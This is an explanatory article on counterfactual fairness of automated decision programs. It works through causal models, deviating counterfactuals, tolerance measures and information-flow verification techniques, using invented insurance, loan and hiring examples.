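# Counterfactual fairness of programs: how deviating counterfactuals are defined and bounded

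## What does counterfactual fairness ask about a program?

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging automated decisions about people. A decision meets the criterion if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, such as another sex or race, and had everything that group membership influences changed accordingly. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed the criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) for machine learning predictions in areas such as insurance, lending and policing. A deviating counterfactual is a decision that the person would have received as a member of another group and that differs from the actual decision.

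Counterfactual fairness applies to any procedure that turns facts about a person into a decision, whether written by hand or learned by a computer. Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, treat such a procedure as a program P(g, u) with two inputs. The protected attribute g is the characteristic that should not change the decision, such as sex, race or age, and its possible values are the groups. The input u holds everything else, such as a credit score or the engine power of a car. The program returns a decision, usually yes or no. It is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same decision. A program that uses random numbers also fits if those numbers are treated as part of u. People choose which attributes to protect before applying the criterion.

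### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Leaving g out of a program may not stop it from changing a decision, because u can depend on g. Under the standard that Kusner and colleagues list as "fairness through unawareness", an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use a protected attribute. In 2016 Amazon used software to choose which parts of the United States would get free same-day delivery. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) reports that the software did not explicitly consider race, yet it excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood could take part. Race was correlated with the inputs that the software did use. Politicians and citizens demanded the service for minority neighbourhoods in Boston, New York City and Chicago, and the company reversed course within days.

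Kusner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. The insurer can observe a car's colour but not the driver's aggressiveness. Members of a certain race are also more likely to drive red cars, although they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that charges extra for red cars therefore charges members of that race more for a preference that has nothing to do with risk, even though its formula does not use race. In a simple linear version of the example, the insurer can correct this by including race in the formula. It can then work out how much of a driver's preference for red comes from race and how much from aggressiveness, and charge only for the aggressiveness.

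### Computing what would have happened

A claim about what would have happened to one driver depends on what causes what. A structural causal model describes these causal relationships with equations. Each equation computes one modelled variable from its direct causes and from background variables, written b, which represent factors outside the model. No variable may cause itself, directly or indirectly. The value of b determines every other variable, so it fully describes a person within the model. Probability enters only through b, whose distribution in the population determines the distribution of every other variable.

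Teuber and Beckert adapted the red-car story to engine power. Their model has four equations:

- gender = b₁
- aggressiveness = b₂
- engine power = 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness
- accident score = 20 × aggressiveness

Gender is 0 or 1, and aggressiveness lies between 0 and 1. The insurer wants to add a surcharge whenever the accident score is above 12, but it can see only gender and engine power. The numbers are invented, and Teuber and Beckert do not claim that such causal links exist.

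An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and recomputes everything that depends on it. Setting gender to 0 means striking out "gender = b₁" and writing "gender = 0" in its place. The other equations stay as they were, so engine power may change while aggressiveness does not. Changes travel only from causes to effects: an intervention on engine power would alter neither the driver's gender nor the driver's aggressiveness. (Scholars dispute whether anyone can meaningfully intervene on race or sex.)

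If a driver in group 1 has a car with an engine power of 7, what would the engine power have been had the driver been in group 0? *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) sets out three steps for answering such questions.

1. Abduction infers the background from the observed facts. Gender is 1, so b₁ = 1. Engine power is 7, so 7 = 3 × 1 + 8 × b₂, which gives b₂ = 0.5.
2. Action sets the attribute. The equation for gender becomes gender = 0.
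3. Prediction recomputes the rest. Engine power is now 3 × 0 + 8 × 0.5 = 4.

In group 0 this driver would have had a weaker engine. The accident score is 20 × 0.5 = 10 in both cases, because aggressiveness did not change.

### The definition, and why the evidence stays the same

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if the following holds for every group g and all observed features u that a person may have, for every decision d, and for every other group g′:

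Pr[ D(g) = d | g, u ] = Pr[ D(g′) = d | g, u ]

Here D(g′) is the decision the person would get after an intervention that sets the protected attribute to g′. The evidence to the right of each bar is the person's actual group and features. The left side therefore describes the actual decision, and the right side describes the counterfactual one.

The definition uses probabilities because the evidence does not always determine b. Suppose the insurer records only whether engine power is above 5, and surcharges every driver with a "yes". A driver in group 1 with a "yes" could have any aggressiveness above 0.25. In group 0, an engine power above 5 requires aggressiveness above 0.625. If aggressiveness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Teuber and Beckert assume, there is a one-half chance that the driver meets that requirement. The chance of a surcharge is 1 on the left side and one half on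 the right, so the program is not counterfactually fair. Equal probabilities do not always mean equal decisions, but they do when g and u determine b, as for the driver with engine power 7.

The right side concerns group g′ but still has g behind the bar because the evidence identifies the person, who belongs to group g. Replacing g with g′ there would make the formula describe someone else. A driver who is actually in group 0 and has an engine power of 7 must have an aggressiveness of 0.875 and an accident score of 17.5. That driver has the same engine power as the driver in group 1 but is far more dangerous. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, makes the general point that a comparison across groups at equal features at best compares different people who happen to share those features. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 definition, adds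 that its authors chose this form partly to show that ignoring the protected attribute is a mistake. The actual group is evidence about b, so a fair predictor may need it.

Pearl illustrates the distinction with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because they know Kennedy was killed and somebody must have done it. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". To evaluate the second sentence, one has to rerun history without Oswald's shot and leave open whether Kennedy dies. Counterfactual fairness calls for the same kind of rerun, with the driver's engine power left open.

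### The test does not freeze the other inputs

Counterfactual fairness asks whether the decision changes when the protected attribute g and its effects change but the background stays fixed. In the original paper, Kusner and colleagues hold constant only the things "which are not causally dependent on" the protected attribute. A common misreading is to change only g and keep every other input as it is. For example, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) says that a fair loan process gives an applicant the same decision under a different race or gender "provided all other attributes remain constant".

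*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), by contrast, correctly warns that changing the sensitive attribute alone does not produce a counterfactual, and *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) recomputes the other features after the intervention.

The simpler test, called the flip test here, is a reasonable test of a different property. Galhotra and colleagues define software as causally fair with respect to an attribute if changing that attribute, with all other inputs held fixed, never changes the output. A tester can check this by running the software twice, without a model of society. The flip test detects whether a program uses g, but it cannot detect any influence that reaches the program through u.

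Two insurance programs show how far apart the tests are. The engine-only program, which Teuber and Beckert fitted to data sampled from their model, adds the surcharge when engine power is at least about 5.6. The two-input program uses gender as well. Its formula follows from a short piece of algebra by Kusner and colleagues. If u = αg + βb and the risk is γb, then a linear regression of risk on both u and g gives the prediction

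(γ/β) × u − (αγ/β) × g = γb,

in which g has cancelled out. With α = 3, β = 8 and γ = 20, the prediction is 2.5 × engine power − 7.5 × gender, and the program adds the surcharge when this exceeds 12. (Teuber and Beckert's regression on sampled data gave 2.48 and −7.49.) For the driver in group 1 with engine power 7, the programs decide as follows.

| | Gender | Engine power | Engine-only program | Two-input program |
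|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual case | 1 | 7 | surcharge | no surcharge |
| Flip test: engine power frozen | 0 | 7 | surcharge | surcharge |
| Counterfactual: engine power recomputed | 0 | 4 | no surcharge | no surcharge |

The engine-only program passes the flip test because it ignores gender, but the driver has a deviating counterfactual, since in group 0 there would have been no surcharge. The two-input program fails the flip test, but it makes the same decision about this driver in both groups once engine power is allowed to change. Passing the flip test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness.

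This matters for methods that use the flip in place of the full computation. *CAFP* (2026) describes a correction that evaluates a model under both values of the protected attribute and averages the two outputs. The correction needs no causal model, and the paper presents it as an approximation to the ideal. For the driver above, the two-input program's scores at engine power 7 are 10 and 17.5. Their average, 13.75, is over the limit of 12, so the driver now gets a surcharge that the original program did not add. If the driver were in group 0, with engine power 4, the average would be 6.25 and there would be no surcharge. In this model, the correction therefore creates a deviating counterfactual for the driver where the original program had none.

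Analysts sometimes hold an input fixed on purpose. *Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) defines a variant that keeps the direct causes of the outcome, other than the protected attribute, at their observed values. In its recruitment example, changing an applicant's gender may change their given name, but their education stays the same because it directly affects job performance. Using this variant implies a judgement that gender's influence on education is acceptable in this decision. The flip test holds every input except the protected attribute fixed without anyone having made that judgement.

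### Programs that are fair by construction

A descendant of g is any variable that g influences, directly or through other variables. Kusner and colleagues prove that any function of non-descendants of g is counterfactually fair, because an intervention on g does not change the non-descendants and so cannot change a decision computed from them. In the insurance model, engine power is a descendant of gender but aggressiveness is not, so an insurer that could measure aggressiveness and used nothing else would have a counterfactually fair program.

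The converse does not hold, since the two-input program uses gender and one of its descendants but is still counterfactually fair because the two influences cancel. Kusner and colleagues caution that the influences will not cancel in general. If gender itself affected the accident score, the same regression would carry that effect into the prediction, and the program would no longer be fair.

The lemma also lets a program use any cause of the protected attribute, because a cause is not a descendant. For example, mother's race is a cause of a person's race, so a program that decided by mother's race alone would satisfy the definition, which may look wrong. The 2017 paper's answer is that the list of protected attributes is then at fault and should also include mother's race. Silva stresses that this is advice about choosing the list, not a requirement of the definition.

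A more practical difficulty is that removing the descendants of the protected attribute may leave little to predict from. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) points out that all or most of the available features can be descendants. Kusner and colleagues had this problem when predicting first-year grades from survey records of 21,790 American law students. They believed that race and sex influenced both the entrance exam scores and the earlier grades, which left no observed feature to use. They therefore estimated a background variable, which they called knowledge, and predicted from that. The root-mean-square error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every feature, including race and sex. A model that left out only race and sex had an error of 0.894, but its predictions still shifted when race was changed in simulations from the fitted causal model.

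### Parity, treatment and impact

Three other terms recur in this literature. Demographic parity means that every group receives positive decisions at the same rate. Disparate treatment means that the decision procedure treats people differently according to the protected attribute. Disparate impact means that the decisions affect the groups unequally, even if the procedure never uses the attribute.

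The engine-only program has a disparate impact without disparate treatment. The two-input program involves disparate treatment but has no disparate impact, because aggressiveness has the same distribution in both groups of the model.

Demographic parity concerns rates, so it can hold even when individual decisions depend heavily on group membership. Teuber and Beckert describe a lending program that grants only small loans to one gender and only large loans to the other. If requested amounts are spread evenly from 1 to 10 and the cut-off is in the middle, half of each group gets credit. Yet an applicant would get the opposite decision if they requested the same amount but belonged to the other gender. Conversely, unequal rates do not prove counterfactual unfairness, because a program may use a background factor that is more common in one group but not caused by group membership. Silva concludes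 that neither demographic parity nor counterfactual fairness implies the other, contradicting a 2023 paper by Rosenblatt and Witter that claimed they were basically equivalent.

### From a causal question to a question about inputs and output

A causal model is a kind of program that, given b, computes the modelled variables one after another. Teuber and Beckert therefore combine the model and the decision program into one program, written Q(g, b) here, which takes a group and the background as inputs. Q sets the protected attribute to g, whatever value b would have produced. It then computes u from the remaining equations and returns P(g, u). A person's actual decision is the output of Q for the group that b produces, and changing only the group input gives the decision under any other group.

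For the engine-only program, Q adds the surcharge when 3g + 8b₂ is at least about 5.6. A driver with an aggressiveness of 0.9 pays it in either group, and a driver at 0.2 pays it in neither. When aggressiveness is between roughly 0.32 and 0.70, the output depends on g, so every driver in that range has a deviating counterfactual. For the two-input program, Q compares 2.5 × (3g + 8b₂) − 7.5g with 12. The terms in g cancel, leaving only the accident score, 20b₂, so no driver has a deviating counterfactual.

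After this step, the causal vocabulary is no longer needed. Somebody has a deviating counterfactual exactly when Q(g, b) and Q(g′, b) differ for some background b that occurs in the population and some pair of groups g and g′. The flip test has the same form, but uses P instead of Q and holds u fixed instead of b. Any tool that can establish whether one input of a program affects its output can therefore examine either.

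The answer for Q is only as reliable as the causal model inside Q. Kusner and colleagues warn that even experiments on every variable could not in general refute a set of structural equations, because infinitely many such sets fit the same data.

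## What counts as a deviating counterfactual?

To find out whether a person has a deviating counterfactual, an analyst runs the combined program Q once for the person's actual group and once for every other group, keeping the background b the same. Teuber and Beckert condense these comparisons into a difference function. Code a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and write g(b) for the group that the background b produces. Then

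Diff(b) = max over all groups g′ of | Q(g(b), b) − Q(g′, b) |.

For a yes-or-no decision, Diff(b) is 1 if the person has at least one deviating counterfactual and 0 otherwise. The deviation probability, Pr[Diff(b) = 1], is the chance that a randomly drawn person has at least one.

Under the engine-only insurance program, only drivers with an aggressiveness between roughly 0.32 and 0.70 have a deviating counterfactual. That range is 3/8 wide and aggressiveness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the deviation probability is 0.375, compared with 0 for the two-input program.

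The deviation probability is the share of people whose decision would change in at least one other group. With ten age groups, someone whose decision would change in only one other group counts as much as someone whose decision would change in all nine. Adding groups to the comparison can therefore raise the probability but never lower it. In the insurance model, the relative sizes of the groups do not affect the result, which is 0.375 whether group 1 makes up 10% or 90% of drivers. They would affect it if one group were more aggressive than the other.

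### The same decision or the same chances

The difference function compares decisions, whereas the definition by Kusner and colleagues compares probabilities, so counterfactual fairness can be read in two ways. Under the same-decision reading, each person would get the same decision in every group. Under the same-chances reading, people with the same observed features would have the same probability of each decision in every group, but individual decisions could change. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, call the first property "almost sure" counterfactual invariance, which allows exceptions whose total probability is zero, and the second "distributional" counterfactual invariance.

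Fawkes and Evans separate the two with a small program that returns g XOR c, where c is an unrecorded fair coin toss. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal.

| Hidden coin c | Decision in group 0 | Decision in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | no |

Half of each group gets a yes. If everyone in group 0 had been in group 1, half of them would still have got a yes, so both sides of Kusner and colleagues' formula equal one half and the program satisfies it. But each row of the table has one yes and one no, so every person's decision would have flipped if their group had been different, and the deviation probability is 1.

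Two other programs produce the same statistics. One ignores g and returns c, so its deviation probability is 0. The other tosses a separate coin for each group and returns the result for the person's group. The two coins disagree half the time, so its deviation probability is 1/2.

In the supplement to their paper, Kusner and colleagues considered the same-decision reading but decided against it, because they found it less elegant and were unsure whether independent randomness, as with separate coins, is unfair at all. That doubt is reasonable for separate coins, because a different group would only have meant a different draw. It is harder to extend to the XOR program, which uses the group to reverse the result of the same draw.

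If the coin toss is recorded as part of the input u, the program becomes deterministic and no longer satisfies Kusner and colleagues' definition, although its code has not changed. Suppose a person in group 0 has a recorded toss of 1. The decision is yes with probability 1, but the same toss in group 1 would give yes with probability 0. An audit of a randomised program should therefore state whether the evidence includes the random numbers.

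### Why the readings agree for programs with observed inputs

If a program is deterministic and reads only observed inputs, the two readings agree. To prove this, take any group g and features u that occur in the population, and let d = P(g, u).

1. Everyone with this g and u gets the decision d, so Pr[D(g) = d | g, u] = 1.
2. If the program satisfies Kusner and colleagues' definition, then Pr[D(g′) = d | g, u] = 1 for every other group g′.
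3. Among these people, the chance of a different decision in g′ is therefore 0. There are finitely many groups, so the chance of a different decision in any of them is also 0.
4. The same holds for every combination of g and u, so the deviation probability for the whole population is 0.

Conversely, if the deviation probability is 0, each person's decisions agree across groups, and so do the probabilities.

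With the hidden coin, decisions that change from yes to no offset decisions that change from no to yes among people with the same records. This cannot happen if the records determine the decision, because people with the same g and u then all start with the same decision, and any changes among them go in the same direction.

Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that the same-decision reading implies the same-chances reading for any evidence, but the reverse is guaranteed only when the evidence includes the decision itself. Knowing every input of a deterministic program is enough, because the inputs determine the decision.

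Kusner and colleagues claim agreement under the weaker condition that the predictor is a deterministic function of the background variables and the observed features. This condition is too broad. Suppose u is an exact copy of g, and the program returns u XOR c, where c is an unrecorded background variable. The program meets their condition and satisfies the same-chances reading, but changing g flips everyone's decision. Their learning algorithm avoids this problem because it uses only variables that g does not influence.

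Other researchers had already questioned whether the definition is about individuals. *Capuchin* (2019), a paper on repairing databases, objects that it captures individual-level fairness only under certain assumptions. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), by Plecko and Bareinboim, calls the definition somewhat ambiguous and separates three versions, which compare a single person's decisions, that person's probabilities, and probabilities in a population. The first two are equivalent because nothing random remains once b is fixed. The XOR program satisfies only the population version.

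### The size of the counterfactual effect

The agreement proof also links individual flips to a difference in probabilities. For two groups, the counterfactual effect among people with a given g and u is

effect = Pr[D(1) = yes | g, u] − Pr[D(0) = yes | g, u].

Suppose that these people are in group 1 and that a deterministic program gives them all a yes. The first term is 1, so the effect is 1 − Pr[D(0) = yes | g, u]. This is the chance of a no in group 0, which is their deviation probability. If the program gives them all a no, the first term is 0 and the effect is minus their deviation probability. The same steps work for people in group 0 with the signs reversed. In every case,

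| effect | = deviation probability among people with this g and u.

One example is the insurer that records only whether engine power is above 5. In the table, each group contains half of all drivers, and "yes" means a surcharge.

| Group and record | Share of drivers | Actual decision | Chance of a surcharge in the other group | Counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, above 5 | 37.5% | surcharge | 0.5 | 0.5 |
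| Group 1, not above 5 | 12.5% | no surcharge | 0 | 0 |
| Group 0, above 5 | 18.75% | surcharge | 1 | 0 |
| Group 0, not above 5 | 31.25% | no surcharge | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Weighting the effects by the shares gives 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.3125 × 0.6 = 0.375, the deviation probability for all drivers.

All the effects in this table have the same sign or are zero, but in general an analyst has to take absolute values before averaging, because effects with opposite signs cancel. For the XOR program with a recorded coin, the effect is 1 for people with a toss of 0 and −1 for people with a toss of 1, so the plain average is 0 even though every decision flips. For the same reason, an effect computed from only some of the program's inputs can be smaller than the deviation probability, but never larger.

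With more than two groups, comparing people's actual group with each of the others gives the share of people whose decision would change in that other group. The deviation probability is at least the largest of these shares and at most their sum. It is less than the sum when some people's decisions would change in more than one other group.

### What independence in the records can establish

Analysts often check whether decisions are statistically independent of the protected attribute, either overall or among people with similar features. Fawkes and Evans prove that same-decision fairness implies some of these independences and that the converse is false.

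Fawkes and Evans give an example with two groups and four types of people: those who would always get a yes, those who would never get one, those who would get one only in group 1, and those who would get one only in group 0. Suppose the types are equally common in both groups and both groups get a yes at the same rate, r. The two types whose decision depends on the group must then be equally common. Each can make up any share of the population from 0 to the smaller of r and 1 − r, so the deviation probability can be anything from 0 to twice that limit. If half of each group gets a yes, it can be anything from 0 to 1. If a tenth does, it can be at most 0.2, but this limit comes from the low rate, not from the independence. They conclude that no set of independences alone bounds the share of people whose decision would stay the same.

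In Silva's example, the program reads only observed inputs. It standardises a normally distributed score by subtracting the average of the person's group and dividing by the group's standard deviation, so the results have the same distribution in both groups. But counterfactual fairness also depends on the correlation ρ between the score a person has in one group and the score the same person would have in the other. Someone whose standardised score is x would on average have ρx in the other group, with a variance of 1 − ρ². The program is therefore counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1. If it outputs yes for everyone above their group's average, the deviation probability is arccos(ρ)/π, which is 0 for ρ = 1, one third for ρ = 0.5 and one half for ρ = 0. No experiment can measure ρ, because nobody has a score in both groups.

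Fawkes and Evans also prove that when all variables are discrete, almost every causal model allows exact fairness only for programs that use no descendants of g. If every available feature is a descendant of g, only a program that gives everyone the same decision is exactly fair. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible models. A program that uses a descendant of g is exactly fair only if the model's probabilities satisfy a polynomial equation, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume.

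One exception, adapted from their paper, is a feature u that equals a coin toss plus 2 for members of group 1. A program that outputs yes when u is even is fair, since adding 2 doesn't change whether u is even. Now suppose that for one person in a thousand, membership of group 1 adds 1 instead of 2. The program is no longer exactly fair, but its deviation probability is only 0.001. The theorem rules out a deviation probability of exactly zero in almost every model, but it allows very small ones.

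### Tolerances for the size and frequency of differences

Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, defined an approximate version of counterfactual fairness. They wanted predictors that would be fair under several competing causal models at once, and exact fairness under many models tends to leave only constant predictions. Write f(g) for the score that a person would get in group g. A predictor meets their condition if, for all observed g and u and every other group g′,

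Pr( | f(g) − f(g′) | ≤ ε | g, u ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The tolerance ε limits the size of a difference, and δ limits how often a difference may exceed ε. Setting both to zero gives the same-decision reading, which Russell and colleagues note is stricter than the 2017 definition. The XOR program with a hidden coin therefore fails the same-decision reading.

For yes-or-no decisions, a difference is either 0 or 1, so any ε below 1 has the same effect as ε = 0. The condition then limits the share of deviating decisions separately for each set of features and each other group. The insurer that records only "above 5" needs a δ of at least 0.6, because 60% of the drivers in group 0 with a "no" would have paid a surcharge in group 1. Its deviation probability across all drivers is only 0.375. If a program's decisions depend on the group only for a recognisable 1% of people, and always do for them, the deviation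 probability is just 0.01, but δ must be 1. Reporting both numbers is useful because an average over the population can hide a small set of people who are treated very differently.

Russell and colleagues relaxed the condition further in their experiments on law school grades and reoffending. They chose predictors that met it for at least 95% of individuals and tried values of δ up to 0.5. When δ is 0.5, the predicted score may differ by more than ε in up to half of a person's plausible counterfactuals, and up to 5% of individuals have no guarantee.

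For training, they replaced the limit on how often differences exceed ε with the average amount by which they exceed it. This average is easier to minimise because it changes gradually as the predictor changes, but it doesn't measure the share of people over the limit. An average excess of 0.01 could mean that one person in ten is over the limit by 0.1, or that one in a hundred is over it by 1.

Later papers do not always use the exact definition when they write "counterfactual fairness". In the theoretical analysis of *Towards Counterfactual Fairness Through Auxiliary Variables*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the term for a limit on the size of differences, with no exceptions allowed. But their derivation relies on a rule of thumb that ignores about 0.3% of cases, so it supports a δ of about 0.003, not 0. They also draw a hidden variable separately for the actual and the counterfactual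 case, so part of the difference they bound is random variation between the two draws, which would vanish if the background stayed fixed.

The choice of tolerance can change a result completely. *Simulating counterfactuals* tested three models that predict the risk of loan default, using 1,000 simulated applicants. For each applicant, it measured the gap between the largest and smallest predicted risk over all combinations of gender and ethnicity.

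| | No restriction on inputs | No direct use of gender or ethnicity | Only non-sensitive direct causes of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap exactly 0 | 18% | 27% | 100% |
| Gap below 0.01 | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Median gap | 0.00031 | 0.00032 | 0 |
| Largest gap | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0 |

For the unrestricted model, 82% of applicants have a deviating counterfactual if any difference counts, but only 10% do if differences below 0.01 are ignored. The tiny median gap suggests that most differences are trivial, but the largest, 0.57, would matter to almost any lender. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a single threshold by reporting the whole distribution of absolute differences between actual and counterfactual predictions.

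The gap in the table also differs slightly from Teuber and Beckert's difference function, which measures the largest distance from the actual decision. If a person's score is 0.3 and would be 0.2 or 0.4 in two other groups, the difference function gives 0.1, while the gap between the lowest and highest scores is 0.2. For yes-or-no decisions, the two measures are always equal.

A lender that turns scores into decisions has to choose whether to compare the scores or the decisions. With a cut-off of 0.30, a change in risk from 0.299 to 0.301 reverses the decision, but a change from 0.35 to 0.90 does not. A tolerance on scores therefore does not limit the share of reversed decisions unless few people are close to the cut-off. For more than two outcomes, the right measure depends on whether the outcomes have a natural order. Differences between salaries or loan amounts have a size, so a tolerance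 makes sense. For unordered outcomes, such as assignment to one of several departments, an analyst can only check whether the outcome changes.

### Holding some inputs at their actual values

The loan test in *Simulating counterfactuals* used the paper's own variant of counterfactual fairness, which keeps the outcome's non-sensitive direct causes at their actual values. In this test, those causes include income, savings, education, type of job and length of employment. Other variables, such as the applicant's address, can still change if they depend on gender or ethnicity.

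The model in the last column of the table has a perfect result because it uses only the fixed variables, so its inputs are identical in every comparison. If income were allowed to change with gender or ethnicity, the same model could well have deviating counterfactuals.

Kusner and colleagues discuss the judgement involved in choosing what to hold fixed, using admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women tended to apply for courses with higher rejection rates. Someone who regards the choice of course as the applicant's own can hold it fixed and look only for the differences that remain.

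Teuber and Beckert calculated how such a choice changes the deviation probability. In their invented loan model, an applicant's score is income plus a value for the neighbourhood, and the neighbourhood depends on age group. The program requires a score of 6 from younger applicants and 8 from older ones. If the neighbourhood changes along with age, 23% of people have a deviating counterfactual. For example, a younger applicant with an income of 3 and a neighbourhood value of 2 scores 5, which is below the limit. As an older person, the same applicant might live in a neighbourhood with a value of 5 and reach the required 8. Holding the neighbourhood fixed rules out such cases, and the share falls to 19%.

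Holding inputs fixed can also increase the share. With engine power fixed, as in the flip test, the deviation probability of the engine-only insurance program falls from 0.375 to 0, while that of the two-input program rises from 0 to 0.375. The increase occurs because changing gender now moves the two-input program's score by 7.5. This reverses the decision for drivers in group 1 with an aggressiveness between 0.225 and 0.6, and for drivers in group 0 with an aggressiveness between 0.6 and 0.975. Both ranges are 0.375 wide, which matches the new deviation probability.

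## How can a proof show that no one has a deviating counterfactual?

Running the combined program for a sample of people can reveal deviating counterfactuals, but it cannot rule them out for everyone else. That requires a proof that covers every possible input. Computer security researchers already had methods for such proofs, which they use to show that a program does not reveal secrets.

### Treating the protected attribute as a secret

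A program that checks passwords has two inputs: the correct password, which is secret, and the password the user types, which is public. Its answer, yes or no, is also public. A faulty version might print the correct password. Security researchers say such a program has insecure information flow, because the secret influences something an outsider can see.

The strictest standard, noninterference, requires that changing the secret never changes the output while the public inputs stay the same. Even a good password checker fails it. If the user types 1234, the answer is yes when the correct password is 1234 and no when it is 5678. Engineers accept this leak because the checker would otherwise be useless, and they limit the number of guesses.

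At a workshop in 2022, Beckert, Kirsten and Schefczyk, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Secure Information Flow*, proposed using the same analysis to look for discrimination, with the protected attribute as the secret. The purpose is not to keep anyone's sex or race confidential. Noninterference is useful here because it means that g makes no difference to the decision:

P(g, u) = P(g′, u) for all groups g and g′ and all other inputs u.

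A program with this property passes the flip test on every possible input. Unlike fairness through unawareness, noninterference allows the program to read g. Like the flip test, it misses any influence of g through u, although Beckert and colleagues equated it with counterfactual fairness. They do point out that code analysis can find discrimination through a proxy only if the analyst knows how the proxy and g are correlated, because the code does not contain that information.

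### Why the proof has to cover two runs at once

Suppose a lender's records show that a 60-year-old with a credit score of 7 did not get a loan. This single run can't show whether noninterference holds, because that depends on what a younger applicant with the same score would have got. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) showed that no property of individual runs can express secure information flow, and introduced the term "hyperproperty" for requirements that concern several runs together.

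Most verification tools check individual runs. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011), in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, get around this by joining a program to a renamed copy of itself:

1. The first copy receives g and u, and the second receives g′ and the same u.
2. Both copies run, and the longer program stores their decisions as d and d′.
3. The tool tries to prove that d = d′ at the end, whatever the values of g, g′ and u.

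The statement in step 3 is about a single run of the longer program, so an ordinary verification tool can check it. The tool can treat the inputs as symbols instead of trying out numbers, and work out the conditions under which each copy returns yes.

Teuber and Beckert's loan program, for example, requires a score of 8 from applicants aged 60 or over and a score of 6 from everyone else. The two copies disagree when one age is at least 60, the other is below 60 and the score is 6 or 7. The tool therefore fails to prove step 3 and can report a specific pair of applicants as a counterexample. If the program required a score of 8 at every age, both copies would test only whether the score is at least 8, so they could never disagree.

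Rice's theorem rules out an automatic analysis that finds every leak in every program and never raises a false alarm, as *X-Rays, not Passport Checks* (2014), a set of slides on the analysis tool Joana, notes. Some tools therefore ask a person to help with the proof, while others accept false alarms.

### From equal treatment to equal rates

Teuber and Beckert's Lemma 1 shows that if g and u are statistically independent, a program that satisfies noninterference also satisfies demographic parity, so every group receives each decision at the same rate. The proof starts with an arbitrary decision d and two arbitrary groups g and g′.

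1. The share of group g that gets d is the sum of Pr(u | g) over all inputs u for which P(g, u) = d.
2. Since g and u are independent, Pr(u | g) = Pr(u).
3. By noninterference, P(g, u) = d for exactly the same inputs u as P(g′, u) = d.
4. The sum for group g′ therefore has the same terms, and the two shares are equal.

The converse is false. The program that gives small loans to one gender and large loans to the other has equal rates, but its decisions depend on g.

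Step 2 requires independence. The engine-only insurance program satisfies noninterference because it never reads gender. But engine power depends on gender, so the program adds a surcharge for about 68% of group 1 and 30% of group 0.

Even when g and u are independent, noninterference of P does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Suppose u = g XOR c, where c is a fair coin toss, and the program returns u. Half of each group has u = 1, so g and u are independent. The program ignores g, so it satisfies noninterference and, by Lemma 1, demographic parity. Yet changing anyone's group while keeping their coin toss would change u and reverse the decision, so the deviation probability is 1. A proof of counterfactual fairness must therefore account for the causal model as well as the program.

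### Applying noninterference to the combined program

Lemma 4 in Teuber and Beckert makes this connection. A yes-or-no program P is counterfactually fair under a causal model exactly when the combined program Q satisfies noninterference, with g as the secret input and b as the public one:

Q(g, b) = Q(g′, b) for all groups g and g′ and every background b that occurs.

The code of Q now specifies how u depends on g, so the analyst does not have to assume that g and u are independent.

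The lemma follows because the two readings of counterfactual fairness agree. P is deterministic and reads only g and u, so it is counterfactually fair exactly when the deviation probability is 0. In that case, each person would get the same decision in every group. Conversely, if Q satisfies noninterference, nobody's decision can change with the group.

Teuber and Beckert's proof moves from equal averages to equal individual decisions without giving a reason, though the agreement between the two readings justifies the step. They state the lemma using a numerical measure called fairness spread, which restricts it to yes-or-no decisions, but the argument above works for any finite set of decisions.

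The proof is immediate for the two-input insurance program because g cancels out of the formula for Q, so the two copies always agree.

The version that Teuber and Beckert fitted to sampled data adds the surcharge when 2.48 × engine power − 7.49 × gender is at least 11.21. Substituting 3g + 8b₂ for engine power gives 19.84b₂ − 0.05g, so g does not quite cancel. Drivers with an aggressiveness between about 0.5650 and 0.5675 would pay the surcharge in group 0 but not in group 1. Teuber and Beckert nevertheless found the program counterfactually fair. This is consistent with their representing fractions as whole numbers of hundredths, since none falls in that range. A proof for inputs in hundredths does not cover a driver with an aggressiveness of 0.566.

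### A hiring function that nobody can read

*Formally Verified Algorithmic Fairness using Information-Flow Tools* (Teuber and Beckert, 2023), a short workshop paper, presents a deliberately obscure hiring function. The function takes an applicant's gender, race, college rank and experience, computes a score, and hires the applicant if the score exceeds a threshold T. While computing the score, it subtracts multiples of 360 for some combinations of gender and race, and later adds numbers back under conditions that look arbitrary. The code is fictional, but a company could have similar code that no current employee understands because the only engineer who did has left.

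Write r for college rank and e for experience. If both lie between 1 and 5, the branches work out as follows.

| Applicant | Score before the last step | Added in the last step | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender 0, race 0 | (r + e) × e − 360e | 360e | (r + e) × e |
| Gender 0, any other race | (r + e) × e | nothing | (r + e) × e |
| Any other gender | (r + e) × e − 360 | 360 | (r + e) × e |

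When r and e are both 1, the code sets a negative score directly to 2, which is the same value. Gender and race affect the intermediate results but never the final score.

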